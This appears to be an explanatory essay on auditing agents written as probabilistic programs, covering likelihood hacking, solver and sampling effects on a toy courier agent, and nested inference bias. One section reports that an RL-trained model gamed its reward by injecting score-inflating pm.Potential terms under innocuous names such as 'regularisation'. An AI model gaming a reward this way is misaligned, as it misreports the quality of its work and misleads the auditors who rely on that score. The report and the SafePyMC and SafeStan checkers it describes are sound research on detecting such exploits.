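observe(Gaussian({mu: slope * x, sigma: 0.1}), y);
```

Because y is continuous, the program assigns it a probability density, a curve with an area of 1 under it. For any given slope, the curve peaks at a height of 3.99, where y lies exactly on the line with that slope. Suppose the program repeats the second line of code. It then multiplies the density by itself, which raises the peak to 15.9 and the area to 2.82. The result is no longer a probability distribution over possible measurements, because its area is not 1. If the noise really is 0.1, about nine measurements in ten get a higher score than before, though the program's predictions are no better. With a noise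 of 1, repeating the line of code would instead reduce the area to 0.28, so double counting doesn't always raise the score.

The same mistake would matter in an agent. The courier with the frost lamp puts the probability of ice at about 1.2 percent when the lamp stays dark. Its program could count that reading twice, in a duplicate line that a reader might well take for a second lamp. That probability would then drop to 0.26 percent, and the expected utility of the shortcut would rise from 5.35 to 8.96. With α at 1, the courier would take the shortcut on 98 percent of dark-lamp mornings instead of 59 percent.

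### What the trained model wrote

For their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues chose an even simpler task, modeling three coin flips. There are only eight possible results, so the researchers could estimate a program's probability for each and add them up. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, write programs in PyMC, a probabilistic language built on Python. At each training step the model wrote 800 programs, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write programs like those that scored well. The two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps.

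PyMC's `pm.Potential`, like WebPPL's `factor`, can add any number to the logarithm of an execution's weight. Statisticians have legitimate uses for it, such as expressing expert knowledge that no standard distribution captures. In most work, adding a constant this way is harmless because it cancels when the inference engine rescales the weights, but it does not cancel in the marginal likelihood. One of the trained model's programs added a constant of about 9.2, which multiplied the program's probability for every possible result by 10,000.

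Such terms appeared in 4.6 percent of the valid programs in the first run (804 of 17,522) and 3.6 percent in the second (606 of 17,042). For comparison, an automatic classifier flagged exploits of any kind in 0.8 percent of 1,400 programs from seven language models that had not had this training.

The comparison is loose because the seven models did not include Qwen3-4B and not every `pm.Potential` term inflates the score. A stricter count includes only programs that score above zero. A valid score on this task can't be positive because it is the logarithm of a probability. The first run had 64 of these programs and the second had 42, or about 0.3 percent of valid programs. The researchers also found exploits in the first batch, before training could have had much effect. At a base rate of 0.8 percent, a batch of 800 would contain about six. So the exploit probably didn't originate in reinforcement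 learning, which had examples to reward from the start.

The names are the most troubling part for an auditor. One program adds a term named "regularisation", which statisticians understand as a standard way to discourage implausible parameter values. The term is −10 × log(|p − 0.5| + 0.000001), where p is the probability of heads. Because |p − 0.5| is at most 0.5, the term is never less than about 6.9. It therefore multiplies the weight of every execution by roughly 1,000 or more, and by far more when p is close to 0.5. A proper prior that favored fair coins would also raise the weight near 0.5, but it would lower it elsewhere.

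Another program has a similar term named "bias_prior". In a separate regression task, the trained model described an injected term in a comment as a prior on the residual variance, meant to "improve identifiability". That term multiplies the weight of each possible noise level by a number proportional to the noise level. The program's actual prior on the noise level has such a long tail that the average of this multiplier is infinite, which makes the program's total weight infinite too.

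Karwowski and colleagues describe such names as camouflage. But the reward did not depend on names, so a likelier explanation than concealment is that Qwen3-4B reproduced the names that usually go with similar terms in human code. This is still a problem for auditors, because a name generated for being typical will look normal whether or not it describes the term accurately.

The code can also lead a reader to blame the wrong line. One program observes the coin flips twice and adds a `pm.Potential` term. Only the term inflates the score. The double observation looks suspicious but doesn't change the score, because the extra distribution is uniform and multiplies every weight by 1. Another program calculates the probability of heads from the observed flips and then uses it to predict those same flips. It gives each of the eight results a probability of 1, so the probabilities add up to 8 instead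 of 1. A check for impossibly high scores would miss this error because the program's score never rises above zero.

In a further experiment, a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote regressions in Stan, another widely used probabilistic language. One exploit has two working lines. The first calculates the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted line), and the second adds the sum of their squares to the score. Every name is accurate, but the program rewards bad predictions because it adds the sum that a standard regression subtracts. It scored 1,842, while the average was about −3. A hurried reader might mistake it for a standard regression, though a careful one who knows the formula would notice the missing minus sign.

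This experiment provides less evidence about what training does, because one of the prompts included an example that scored the data twice, and exploits did not clearly become more common over the 200 steps.

### A language without the loophole

Karwowski and colleagues propose restricting the language. A program must observe each data point exactly once and may not use it before then. It may not add arbitrary numbers to the score or add one density to another, which would give a total of 2, but it may mix densities with weights that sum to 1.

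Any program in a small language with these rules provably gives a total of exactly 1 over all possible data. Each observation multiplies the weight by one proper density, which can depend on the parameters and on earlier data points but not on the data point being scored. Summing over all values of the last data point therefore gives a factor of 1, and the same then holds for each earlier data point in turn, back to the first.

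This makes the average score trustworthy again, because a program can raise it only by getting closer to the true distribution. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, a program that puts the probability at 70 percent scores −0.61 per flip on average, while programs that put it at 50 or 90 percent score −0.69 and −0.76. If the 90 percent program could inject 9.2 into its score, it would score about 8.4 and beat the correct program.

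The researchers built two checkers on this basis. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it contains score terms or custom densities, or if it fails to observe the data provided. It rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked set and accepted the one program in the test that contained no exploit. It cannot catch everything, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while running. SafeStan, a prototype, enforces the rules on the text of programs written in Stan, which has a stricter syntax.

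Karwowski and colleagues report in their abstract that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking during training. The evidence for this is thin. They translated the trained model's PyMC programs into Stan and applied a lighter version of the checks for 12 steps. The checks penalized eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because `pm.Potential` appeared in a comment. None of the 218 programs sampled from training with these checks had a total probability other than 1, compared with 11 of 961 from training without any checks. If the checks had made no difference, a sample of 218 would still have contained no such programs about 8 percent of the time. The theorem does not depend on these results, because it covers any program that follows the rules, whoever wrote it and for whatever reward, as long as the checker enforces them correctly.

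SafeStan's restrictions exclude some existing Stan models. To estimate how many, the researchers collected 1,163 models, had a language model translate them, and compared the results of running the originals and the translations. SafeStan could accept 315 models as they were and another 406 after minor rearrangement, for a total of 62 percent. The most common obstacle was a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every number on an infinite line and so has no finite total. Modelers could replace it with a very wide prior that has a finite total. The researchers project that this change and a built-in way to write mixtures would raise the share to 79.5 percent.

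The rules are more limiting for agents. Utilities enter the courier program through line 13, `factor(alpha * eu)`, which adds an arbitrary number to the score, and the rules forbid that. The small language in the proof also lacks nested inference, which the courier uses to calculate expected utility. An auditor could apply rules like these to an agent's model of the world, but would need a different check for the code that turns the model and the utilities into a choice.

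### Honest programs that are wrong

A program can pass SafeStan and still describe the world badly. Suppose a depot receives four parcels a day on average, with a variance of 12, and its van holds 11. One program models the daily count with a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, and predicts that the van will overflow about once in 1,100 days. Another uses a negative binomial distribution, which can match the larger variance, and predicts an overflow about once in 26 days. Both programs are normalized and look like reasonable models of a count. An auditor can't tell which is right without seeing the depot's records.

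Errors like this are common when language models write the code. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write probabilistic programs from neutral task descriptions. Between 15 and 47 percent of the programs that ran were statistically wrong for the data. Unit tests, which checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, caught none of them.

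Comparing a program's predictions with data works much better. One method is to simulate new data from the fitted program and check whether they resemble the real data. This would expose the Poisson program, because its simulated counts would vary too little. On a benchmark of 200 faulty programs, a set of such checks detected 62 percent of the faults. It detected 78 percent when the researchers also fitted a small library of standard models for comparison, and 88 percent when they supplied the correct program. The false alarm rate was 2 percent in each case.

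A weak check can also do harm. When Xu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a faulty program had passed its unit tests, it repaired 25 percent of the errors that no one could have found from the code alone. When they told it only that the program might be wrong, it repaired 75 percent. Each figure comes from about a dozen attempts, but the effect was statistically significant across the models they tested. A SafeStan certificate might similarly mislead a human auditor who took it to mean more than that the probabilities add up to 1.

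Neither kind of check applies to the courier's utilities. The auditor has to settle those with the owner of the parcels, using words like "crash" and "on time". Suppose someone had swapped the utilities of a crash and an early delivery by mistake. The shortcut would look even worse, and the courier would keep taking the safe road, so testing its behavior wouldn't reveal the mistake. But anyone who read the table would see a utility of 10 next to `crash` and know that something was wrong. Reading the table wouldn't help if the delivery software recorded "on time" whenever the driver scanned a parcel. The courier's goal would then be to get parcels scanned, but the table would look fine.

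## The case that the solver decides what the agent does

An auditor who has confirmed that every name and number in the sixteen-line courier program is right still doesn't know which road the courier will take. That also depends on the inference method, its settings, the computing time available and the random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws), none of which is readable task code. Skeptics conclude that the solver is as much a part of the agent as the utility function, because changing either can change the action.

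Solvers can't find the exact answer to most problems of interest. If they always could, this argument would have little force, because every exact method finds the same answer.

### How hard exact solutions are

Planning takes fairly little computation when an agent can see what state it is in. For a problem with K states, K actions and K time steps, the standard method takes time proportional to K⁴ (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*), so doubling K multiplies the time by 16. But when the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

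Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with unlimited time but memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and computer scientists doubt that fast algorithms for them exist. Even after unlimited preparation, an agent would probably need too much time or memory at each step to follow an optimal policy.

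In some infinite-horizon versions of the problem, it is undecidable whether any policy achieves more than a given value, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that no fast algorithm can come within a fixed fraction of the optimum on every finite-horizon POMDP, unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast algorithm.

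Short task code is much easier to read than a table of every state, but it may be no easier to solve. A program with twenty yes-or-no variables can describe about a million states in twenty lines. Lusena and colleagues proved that for problems written this compactly, even approximate planning with fully visible states takes more than polynomial time in the length of the description in the worst case.

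Updating a belief can be hard even without any planning. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a Bayes net can encode any puzzle that asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a logical formula. An engine that could quickly compute probabilities in every Bayes net could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. In technical terms, exact inference is NP-hard, and so is approximate inference if the engine must come within a set margin of the right probability on every network.

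These results are all about the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every problem, but a particular agent's problem may be easy, and the courier's takes two lines of arithmetic. Lusena and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, proved that approximate inference is efficient in networks without extreme conditional probabilities, which roughly means that no outcome is enormously more probable in one circumstance than in another. The problem of the courier with the frost lamp violates this condition, because a fifth of trips on ice end in a crash and none on a dry road do. It is still trivial to solve, so a problem that fails the condition isn't necessarily hard.

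The important condition for planning is how much the observations reveal. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm for POMDPs whose observations are informative enough. Dobson and colleagues have since weakened the requirement, assuming that a guess based only on the latest observation has at least some fixed chance of being right, whatever the true state. The frost lamp meets this requirement because guessing "ice" when it is lit and "dry" when it is dark is right on 80 percent of icy days and 90 percent of dry ones. At least one of the last three guesses is then right with at least 99.2 percent probability, so a planner can replace most of the distant past with a short summary.

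Quasipolynomial time is much better than exponential time, but it isn't fast. If K is 1,000, K^(ln K) has 21 digits, while 2^K has 302.

An auditor also can't treat a guarantee about value as a guarantee about actions. Suppose a planner guarantees an expected utility within 1 of the optimum. The original courier loses 15.1 in expected utility each time it takes the shortcut, so it could still take it on up to 6.6 percent of trips. In the frost-lamp version, the two roads differ by only 0.35 when the lamp is dark, so the courier could then take either one every time.

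### Thirty simulated trips

Planners for large POMDPs therefore usually rely on sampling. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) describes how these planners simulate many possible futures from the agent's current belief and average the rewards. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations.

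Suppose the courier's solver simulates n trips on each road and takes the road with the higher average utility. The average for the safe road is always 5. If k of the n trips on the shortcut end in a crash, the average for the shortcut is

10 − 2010 × k/n

This is more than 5 only if k/n is less than 1/402. With 30 trips, a single crash brings the average down to −57, so the courier takes the shortcut only if none of the 30 trips ends in a crash. The probability of that is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. With 300 trips, the rule is the same and the probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. With 1,000 trips, the shortcut stays ahead even after two crashes, so three probabilities have to be added:

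- no crash: 0.004%
- one crash: 0.044%
- two crashes: 0.220%

The total is about 0.27 percent. An exact solver that takes the better road would never choose the shortcut.

| Simulated trips per road | Crashes that leave the shortcut ahead | How often the courier takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 74% |
| 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 401 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 403 | 0 or 1 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.27% |

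The world model and the utilities are the same in every row. With 30 simulated trips, the courier has a real crash about once in 135 deliveries, and with 1,000 trips, about once in 37,000. Softmax choice with α at 1, as in the original program, would lower the 74 percent figure only to 73.5 percent.

The table also shows that more computation can make the courier worse. With 401 simulated trips, one crash is enough to rule out the shortcut. With 403, the shortcut's average stays slightly above 5 despite one crash, and the rate of wrong choices rises from 1.8 to 8.8 percent. An auditor who tested the courier with 401 trips would be wrong to assume that a few more could only help.

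A standard error would mislead her too. The utility of a trip on the shortcut has a standard deviation of 200, so an average over 30 trips has a standard error of about 37. If the errors followed a bell curve, the shortcut would appear better in 34 percent of decisions. The true figure is more than twice that because the errors are lopsided. Most sets of 30 trips contain no crash, which makes the shortcut's average utility 20.1 too high, while in the rest the average is too low, usually by much more.

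The random seed determines which kind of set of simulated trips the courier gets. If two identical couriers each simulate 30 trips with different seeds, they choose different roads on 39 percent of mornings. If the programmer has fixed the seed and the solver restarts from it for each decision, a courier takes the same road every day. For about three-quarters of seeds, that road is the shortcut. Someone who watched such a courier for a month would see no sign that the choice depended on chance.

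### When a few samples are enough

Thirty samples would be plenty for many decisions. *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) argues that people often decide from one or a few samples, and that this can be the best policy when thinking takes time.

The simplest case Vul and colleagues consider is a choice between two options, exactly one of which is right. The agent draws possible states of the world from its belief and picks the option that is right in most of them. If p is the probability that the better option is right, an agent with unlimited samples succeeds with probability p. Vul and colleagues treat all values of p from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. On average, a random guess is then right 50 percent of the time, and a choice based on unlimited samples is right 75 percent of the time. One sample raises accuracy from 50 to 67 percent, two-thirds of the possible improvement,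 and three samples raise it to 70 percent.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample. In the time it takes to draw 120 samples, an agent that uses one sample per decision can make 20 decisions and earns 6.7 on average. An agent that uses three can make only 15 and earns 6 on average. Vul and colleagues find that, with these payoffs, one sample per decision is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

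This is a good argument against demanding needless precision. The courier only needs to know which road is better, not exactly how much the shortcut is worth. But the calculation depends on every right answer being equally valuable and every wrong answer being equally harmful. The shortcut is the better road on 99 percent of trips and still the wrong choice, because it is so much worse on the other 1 percent. Vul and colleagues recognize this exception and give the example of Russian roulette, where an agent that imagines only a few outcomes may miss the one in which the gun fires.

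Using few samples is dangerous when a loss is too rare to show up in them but large enough to determine the right choice. If crashes on the shortcut were ten times as frequent but a tenth as bad, with a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −200, the expected utility of the shortcut would be −11, close to the original −10.1. With 30 simulated trips, however, the courier would take the shortcut 4.2 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. If crashes had a utility of −200 but kept their original probability of 0.01, the shortcut would be the better road, and overlooking crashes would do no harm.

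Researchers have found the same weakness outside toy courier examples. In *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) tested a common rule for learning which of two options is better by trying them. One option usually cost about 30 and the other about 70, but each also had a 10 percent chance of costing 1,000. When tuned for the ordinary costs, the rule picked the better option only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choice.

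A solver can compensate by using importance sampling, which here means simulating disasters more often than they happen and giving each one less weight. In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) added this method to a leading POMDP planner to improve its performance when critical events are rare. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar. A follow-up, *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, proposes that the tendency to overestimate extreme events may be a rational use of limited thinking time.

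With importance sampling, 30 simulated trips are about as good for the courier as 1,000 ordinary ones. Suppose the solver gives each simulated trip on the shortcut a 50 percent chance of crashing instead of 1 percent. It must then multiply the utility of each crash by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and that of each early delivery by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, which keeps the average right in the long run. With 30 simulated trips, the shortcut now comes out ahead only if seven or fewer end in a crash, which happens 0.26 percent of the time.

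Defenders of readable code can fairly take this as evidence that a good solver closes most of the gap. But the two couriers have the same task code and the same number of samples, and one takes the shortcut nearly 300 times as often as the other. The auditor therefore has to know which solver the agent uses. She also has to check that its samples are exact and independent, as Vul and colleagues assume. Real samplers can get stuck, as one WebPPL user found when each run gave a different, fully confident answer (Davis, *Enumerate vs. MCMC in Infer*, 2020).

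### What one readable line can stand for

The solver discussed so far is general software outside the task code. Programmers can also call a specialized planner from within the code. One clearly named line then runs a large amount of software that nobody reads.

In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) deliberately kept the route planner outside their probabilistic code. They wanted to infer where a drone or a person was heading from the first part of its path. Each of their three main examples takes fewer than 50 lines of probabilistic code. The programs draw a possible goal at random, call a function named `agent_path` to generate a route to it, and compare the route with the observed movement. The researchers wrote `agent_path` in C, a lower-level language, and imported it into the probabilistic language Venture.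 Treating existing planners as black boxes saves programmers from rewriting them, and the optimized C code is faster.

The function grows a tree of random points outward from the start, avoiding obstacles, until it finds a clear line from the tree to the goal. It then removes unnecessary points from the path and makes small random changes, keeping those that shorten it. It can repeat this procedure several times and return the shortest path. A single call can involve thousands of random choices, none of which appear in the short program.

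The planner's route depends heavily on the number of refinements and the number of restarts. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the planner 60 times with each of three combinations of these settings. With one start and no refinement, the paths varied widely. With one start and 1,000 refinements, they clustered around several routes, each shorter than similar routes but not necessarily the shortest overall. With ten starts and 1,000 refinements, they clustered around the shortest route.

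Restarts are effective because only one has to succeed. If a single start found the right way around the obstacles 60 percent of the time, the best of ten would find it 99.99 percent of the time. An auditor who read "go from the depot to the customer by the shortest path" would be right about the ten-start agent on almost every trip, but wrong about the single-start agent on four trips out of ten.

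These programs model other agents' movements and don't control a robot, so they are evidence of how programmers build such software, not of a failed audit. But they do raise a problem for locating faults by comparing an agent with the exact answer. Calculating the exact probability that `agent_path` returns a given route is intractable, because an engine would have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of internal choices that lead to it. If a courier chose its roads with this function, the auditor couldn't calculate even the written policy exactly and would have to estimate it by running the planner.

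### Writing the settings down

Defenders can reply that programmers can write the solver's settings into the code, as in the restaurant-choosing agent, which specifies `method: 'enumerate'`. The courier's inner call could become `Infer({method: 'forward', samples: 30, ...})`, which runs the model 30 times and tallies the results. If the program also fixes the seed and names the version of the engine, anyone can reproduce the courier's decision.

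Disclosing the solver's settings is worthwhile and answers the complaint that the solver is hidden, but it doesn't tell a reader what the settings do. Someone who sees `samples: 30` can't read the 74 percent error rate from it. To find that rate, she has to notice that the crash is rare, work out how many simulated crashes would reverse the choice, and calculate 0.99³⁰. The effect of 30 samples also depends on the task, since the error rate falls to 4.2 percent if crashes are ten times as frequent and a tenth as bad. A reader comparing versions of the program with 401 and 403 samples would probably ignore the difference.

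A one-word setting can matter as much as a numeric one. One of WebPPL's sampling methods has an option called `importance`. By default, if the programmer has supplied a substitute distribution for a random choice, such as one that makes crashes more frequent in simulation, the engine samples from it. Setting `importance` to `'ignoreGuide'` makes the engine draw crashes at their ordinary rate instead.

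The same difficulty weakens the argument that engineers can test a shared solver once and then check only the short program for each new agent. They can test once whether the solver draws samples correctly, but whether 30 samples are enough depends on each task's probabilities and utilities. They have to check this again for every program and whenever someone edits a number.

Some of what determines the action may also be missing from the program's text. In *Discrepancy in performance of "Infer" operator*, Davis (2020) described running a short WebPPL program with the default options on two systems. On a local installation, it took about two seconds and seemed to give the right distribution. On WebPPL's demonstration page, the same program hit a five-second limit on exact enumeration. The engine then tried one sampling method, which was too slow, and switched to another. If a larger version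 of the courier program behaved like this, the courier might take the safe road when its computer was idle but gamble, based on 100 samples, when the computer was busy.

An auditor could deal with much of this by running the courier a thousand times under realistic conditions and counting how often it takes the shortcut. With 30 simulated trips per decision and a different seed for each run, she would get roughly 71 to 77 percent. She could run the same test on a neural network without reading any code. The code would also let her work out that the right figure is practically zero, but only because the courier's problem is small enough to solve exactly.

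## How approximate inference departs from the written program

More sampling corrects some of an agent's errors but not all of them. A courier agent that simulates 1,000 trips on each road makes far fewer mistakes than one that simulates 30, so its owner could attribute the mistakes to too little computing time. But when a program runs one inference inside another, an agent can sample indefinitely and still settle on the wrong choice. A sampler can also miss a possibility that should decide the action, and its output may not show the omission.

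### A gamble that benefits from noise

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by softmax, with α = 10. Action A is always worth 1. Action B is worth 0 or 1.9 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 0.95. The exact weights are e¹⁰ for A and e⁹·⁵ for B, so the agent should pick B 38 percent of the time.

Now suppose the engine samples at both levels. The outer sampler draws an action. The inner sampler draws M outcomes of that action and averages their utilities, and the outer sampler weights the action by exp(10 × average). The engine repeats this many times, with fresh inner draws each time, and adds up the weights for each action. In the long run, each action's share of the total is proportional to its expected weight.

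The average for A is always 1, so its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If M is 1, the average for B is either 0 or 1.9, and its weight is either 1 or e¹⁹, which is about 178 million. The mean of those two weights is about 89 million, so the agent picks B almost every time.

For larger M, the weight of B is a product of M independent factors, each of which is 1 or e^(19/M) with equal probability. Its expected value is therefore

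((1 + e^(19/M)) / 2)^M

| Inner draws per estimate (M) | Expected weight of B relative to A | How often the agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,052 | 99.98% |
| 10 | 31.9 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 39% |
| Exact calculation | 0.61 | 38% |

These figures are an illustrative calculation, not a published result. They assume perfect inner draws and an unlimited number of outer ones.

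Noise favors the gamble because the exponential function curves upward. Overestimating B's utility by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 148, and underestimating it by 0.5 divides the weight by 148, so the average of the two is 74 times the correct weight. A has no noise, so its weight is not inflated. When M is large, noise adds roughly α² × variance / 2M to the logarithm of B's weight, which is about 45/M here. B's weight catches up with A's when this increase is at least 0.5, which happens when M is 90 or less.

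When M is 1, the agent behaves exactly like the clairvoyant program, which omits the expectation by mistake. An auditor could therefore approve a program after checking that it includes the expectation, and the agent could still behave like the faulty version.

Raising α, as the agent-modeling book recommends for an agent meant to be optimal, makes the problem worse. With α at 100, the agent picks B only 0.7 percent of the time under exact inference. With 100 inner draws, it almost always picks B, and it needs about 900 draws before it prefers A.

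Repeating the run wouldn't expose the error. With 10 inner draws and a million outer ones, repeated runs would all give close to 97 percent and agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The courier chose the shortcut 74 percent of the time after a single round of 30 simulated trips on each road. If an outer sampler kept repeating those 30-trip estimates and adding up the weights, the courier would choose it 99.1 percent of the time.

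### Why the error has a floor

Statisticians call this kind of calculation nested Monte Carlo. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, proved that its estimates are in general biased, and that both the inner and the outer sample counts must grow without limit for the error to vanish. With one inference inside another and reasonably smooth functions, the mean squared error behaves like

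a/N₀ + b/N₁²

where N₀ is the number of outer draws, N₁ is the number of inner draws for each outer one, and a and b depend on the problem. More outer draws shrink only the first term. If N₁ stays fixed, the error can never fall below b/N₁².

The best way to divide a budget of draws is to increase the number of outer draws as the square of the number of inner draws. A million draws might then consist of 10,000 outer draws with 100 inner draws each. With T total draws and D inferences nested below the outermost one, the mean squared error falls as O(1/T^(2/(D+2))).

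At that rate, cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many draws without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one level of nesting, and 10,000 times as many with two. With one level, the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many draws if an engineer increases both counts equally. Depth matters for agents because planning several steps ahead can put each later choice inside the evaluation of an earlier one. Reasoning about other agents also adds levels. A poker player considering a bluff has to predict the response of an opponent who is trying to infer the player's hand.

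Rainforth and colleagues also identify cases in which nesting requires much less computation. If the outer program uses the inner average linearly, without an exponential or other curved function, the two levels collapse into one ordinary average. The extra computation is also unnecessary if the outer program can pass only a few different values to the inner one. The gambling agent has just two actions, so its engine could pool every outcome it has drawn for B. After 1,000 outer draws with 10 inner draws each, it would have about 5,000 outcomes for B and would pick B about 38 percent of the time, give or take three points. Pooling is a detail of the solver, but it determines whether the agent picks B 97 or 38 percent of the time. An agent with a new belief at every step has too many different situations to pool draws this way.

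The floor is still a concern in 2026. *Neural Non-Equilibrium Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Corrected Boltzmann Sampling* (2026) reports nested estimates that kept rising as the inner sample grew from 8 to 512, though they rose less between 128 and 512. Increasing the outer count would reveal little, so an auditor could test for the problem by quadrupling the inner count and checking whether the agent's choices change.

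### Two draws in place of a distribution

In *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018), Rainforth applied these results to languages that people were using. Whether the inner count has to grow depends on what the outer program takes from the inner one. The courier program puts an estimate, the expected utility, through an exponential, so the inner count has to grow. It also has to grow if the outer program takes a single draw from the inner distribution, for example to simulate what another agent believes, unless the engine can produce exact draws. If the outer program uses only the inner program's total weight, as a factor in its own weight, a fixed inner count is enough, provided the estimate of the total weight is unbiased.

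Rainforth found that existing systems handled the last case correctly and the single draw incorrectly. He tested Anglican, a language descended from Church, on a small nested model and compared its output with a reference calculation that used 5 million outer draws and 1,000 inner ones. Anglican's output differed substantially from the reference and was close to what the model would have given if the engine had ignored the inner observation. By default, Anglican was in effect making two inner draws and choosing between them according to their weights, however long the outer program ran.

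Drawing too few samples can change which road the courier chooses. The frost lamp is dark on 20 percent of icy days and 90 percent of dry ones, so a dark lamp should lower the probability of ice from 5 to 1.2 percent. Suppose the engine instead draws two days from the original 5 percent and picks one with probability proportional to the chance of a dark lamp on that kind of day. Both days are icy with probability 0.0025. Exactly one is icy with probability 0.095, and the engine then picks the icy one with probability 0.2/1.1. This puts the probability of ice at 2.0 percent, which lowers the expected utility of the shortcut from 5.35 to 2.05. The safe road then has the higher expected utility on dark-lamp mornings, although every number in the task code is the same. When the lamp is lit, the two-draw method puts the probability of ice at 8.7 percent instead of 30, but the courier would avoid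 the shortcut either way.

Rainforth notes that the statistician Martyn Plummer found a related fault in WinBUGS and OpenBUGS, two older statistical packages, in 2015. Rainforth's remedy for the fault in Anglican gives later inner calls more draws than earlier ones, for instance by making the number of inner draws grow as the square root of the number of outer draws so far. The engine doesn't have to improve its earlier estimates, and the typical error is eventually at most twice that of the standard method for the same budget. With this change, the test model's output matched the reference.

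Another remedy is to draw from the inner program by rejection, rerunning it until the result fits the observations. Those draws are exact, but they can take a long time. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* gives the example of three events, at least two of which must have happened. A sampler needs about 36 runs for each accepted draw if each event has a probability of 0.1, and about 3,400 if each has a probability of 0.01. Rejection also wouldn't help the gambling agent, whose inner draws are already exact, because its bias comes from averaging a limited number of them and then taking the exponential.

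### What newer systems do

Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues wrote in their textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) that the languages of the time performed nested inference much like the naive method, with inaccurate results. Designers have since found several ways around the problem, but programmers can still run into it.

In WebPPL, for example, a programmer may put one sampling call inside another and keep the default of 100 draws. The inner call then makes only 100 draws each time, however long the outer call runs. Even if those draws were independent, the gambling agent would pick B 49 percent of the time.

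The language memo, which rejects the clairvoyant program, also avoids sampling. It goes through all the possibilities, so the gambling agent would pick B exactly 38 percent of the time. As Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, memo turns programs into array operations that run efficiently on modern hardware. Its documentation recommends the language for nested queries in general. However, every quantity must have a finite number of values. A programmer can divide a continuous quantity into small intervals, but this replaces the sampling error with a rounding error, and the tables grow quickly as the number of quantities increases.

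GenSP, an extension of Gen, keeps sampling but corrects for the bias. The bias arises in draws from a nested program because the engine has to divide by the inner program's total weight, which it can only estimate. Dividing by an estimate introduces bias even when the estimate is right on average. Lew, Ghavamizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Programming with Stochastic Probabilities*, built a compiler that produces unbiased estimates of both the probability density and its reciprocal, and proved it correct. On six test problems, the noise in these estimates had little effect on how fast inference converged.

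Syed and Wang (2023) present a general method for nested averages in *Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations*. They choose the inner sample size at random, usually small but occasionally very large. They apply the outer function to the average of the whole sample, subtract the mean of the function's values at the averages of the two halves, and divide by the probability of choosing that size. Over all possible sizes, these corrections add up to the result for an infinite inner sample. Under suitable smoothness conditions, reducing the error to a tenth takes only 100 times as much computation, at any fixed depth of nesting.

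An agent with softmax choice couldn't use this method directly. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials of its two halves, so every correction is zero or negative. A single estimate of an action's weight can therefore be negative, but a weight can't be, so the engine would have to average many estimates before using them.

Solving part of a program exactly and sampling the rest can also reduce error. The language in *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming* (2025) lets a programmer choose which parts to solve exactly and which to sample. On a benchmark based on a medical monitoring network, an exact solver did not finish within 30 minutes. Sampling everything took 0.4 seconds and gave a total error of 1.17. The mixed program took 14 seconds and reduced the error to 0.36. The paper's appendix mentions a "large variety of different approaches to nested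 inference", so an auditor can't assume that two languages will treat the same nested program alike.

### Average the rewards or average the weights

A programmer can also avoid the bias by changing what the agent maximizes. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) describes a program in which a chaser tries to spot a runner on a map of Bremen. At each step the chaser imagines K paths for itself and, for each of them, L paths for a runner who is trying to stay out of sight. The program takes the exponential of each imagined runner's time in view and then averages the results. Taking the exponential of the average time would have created the nested problem.

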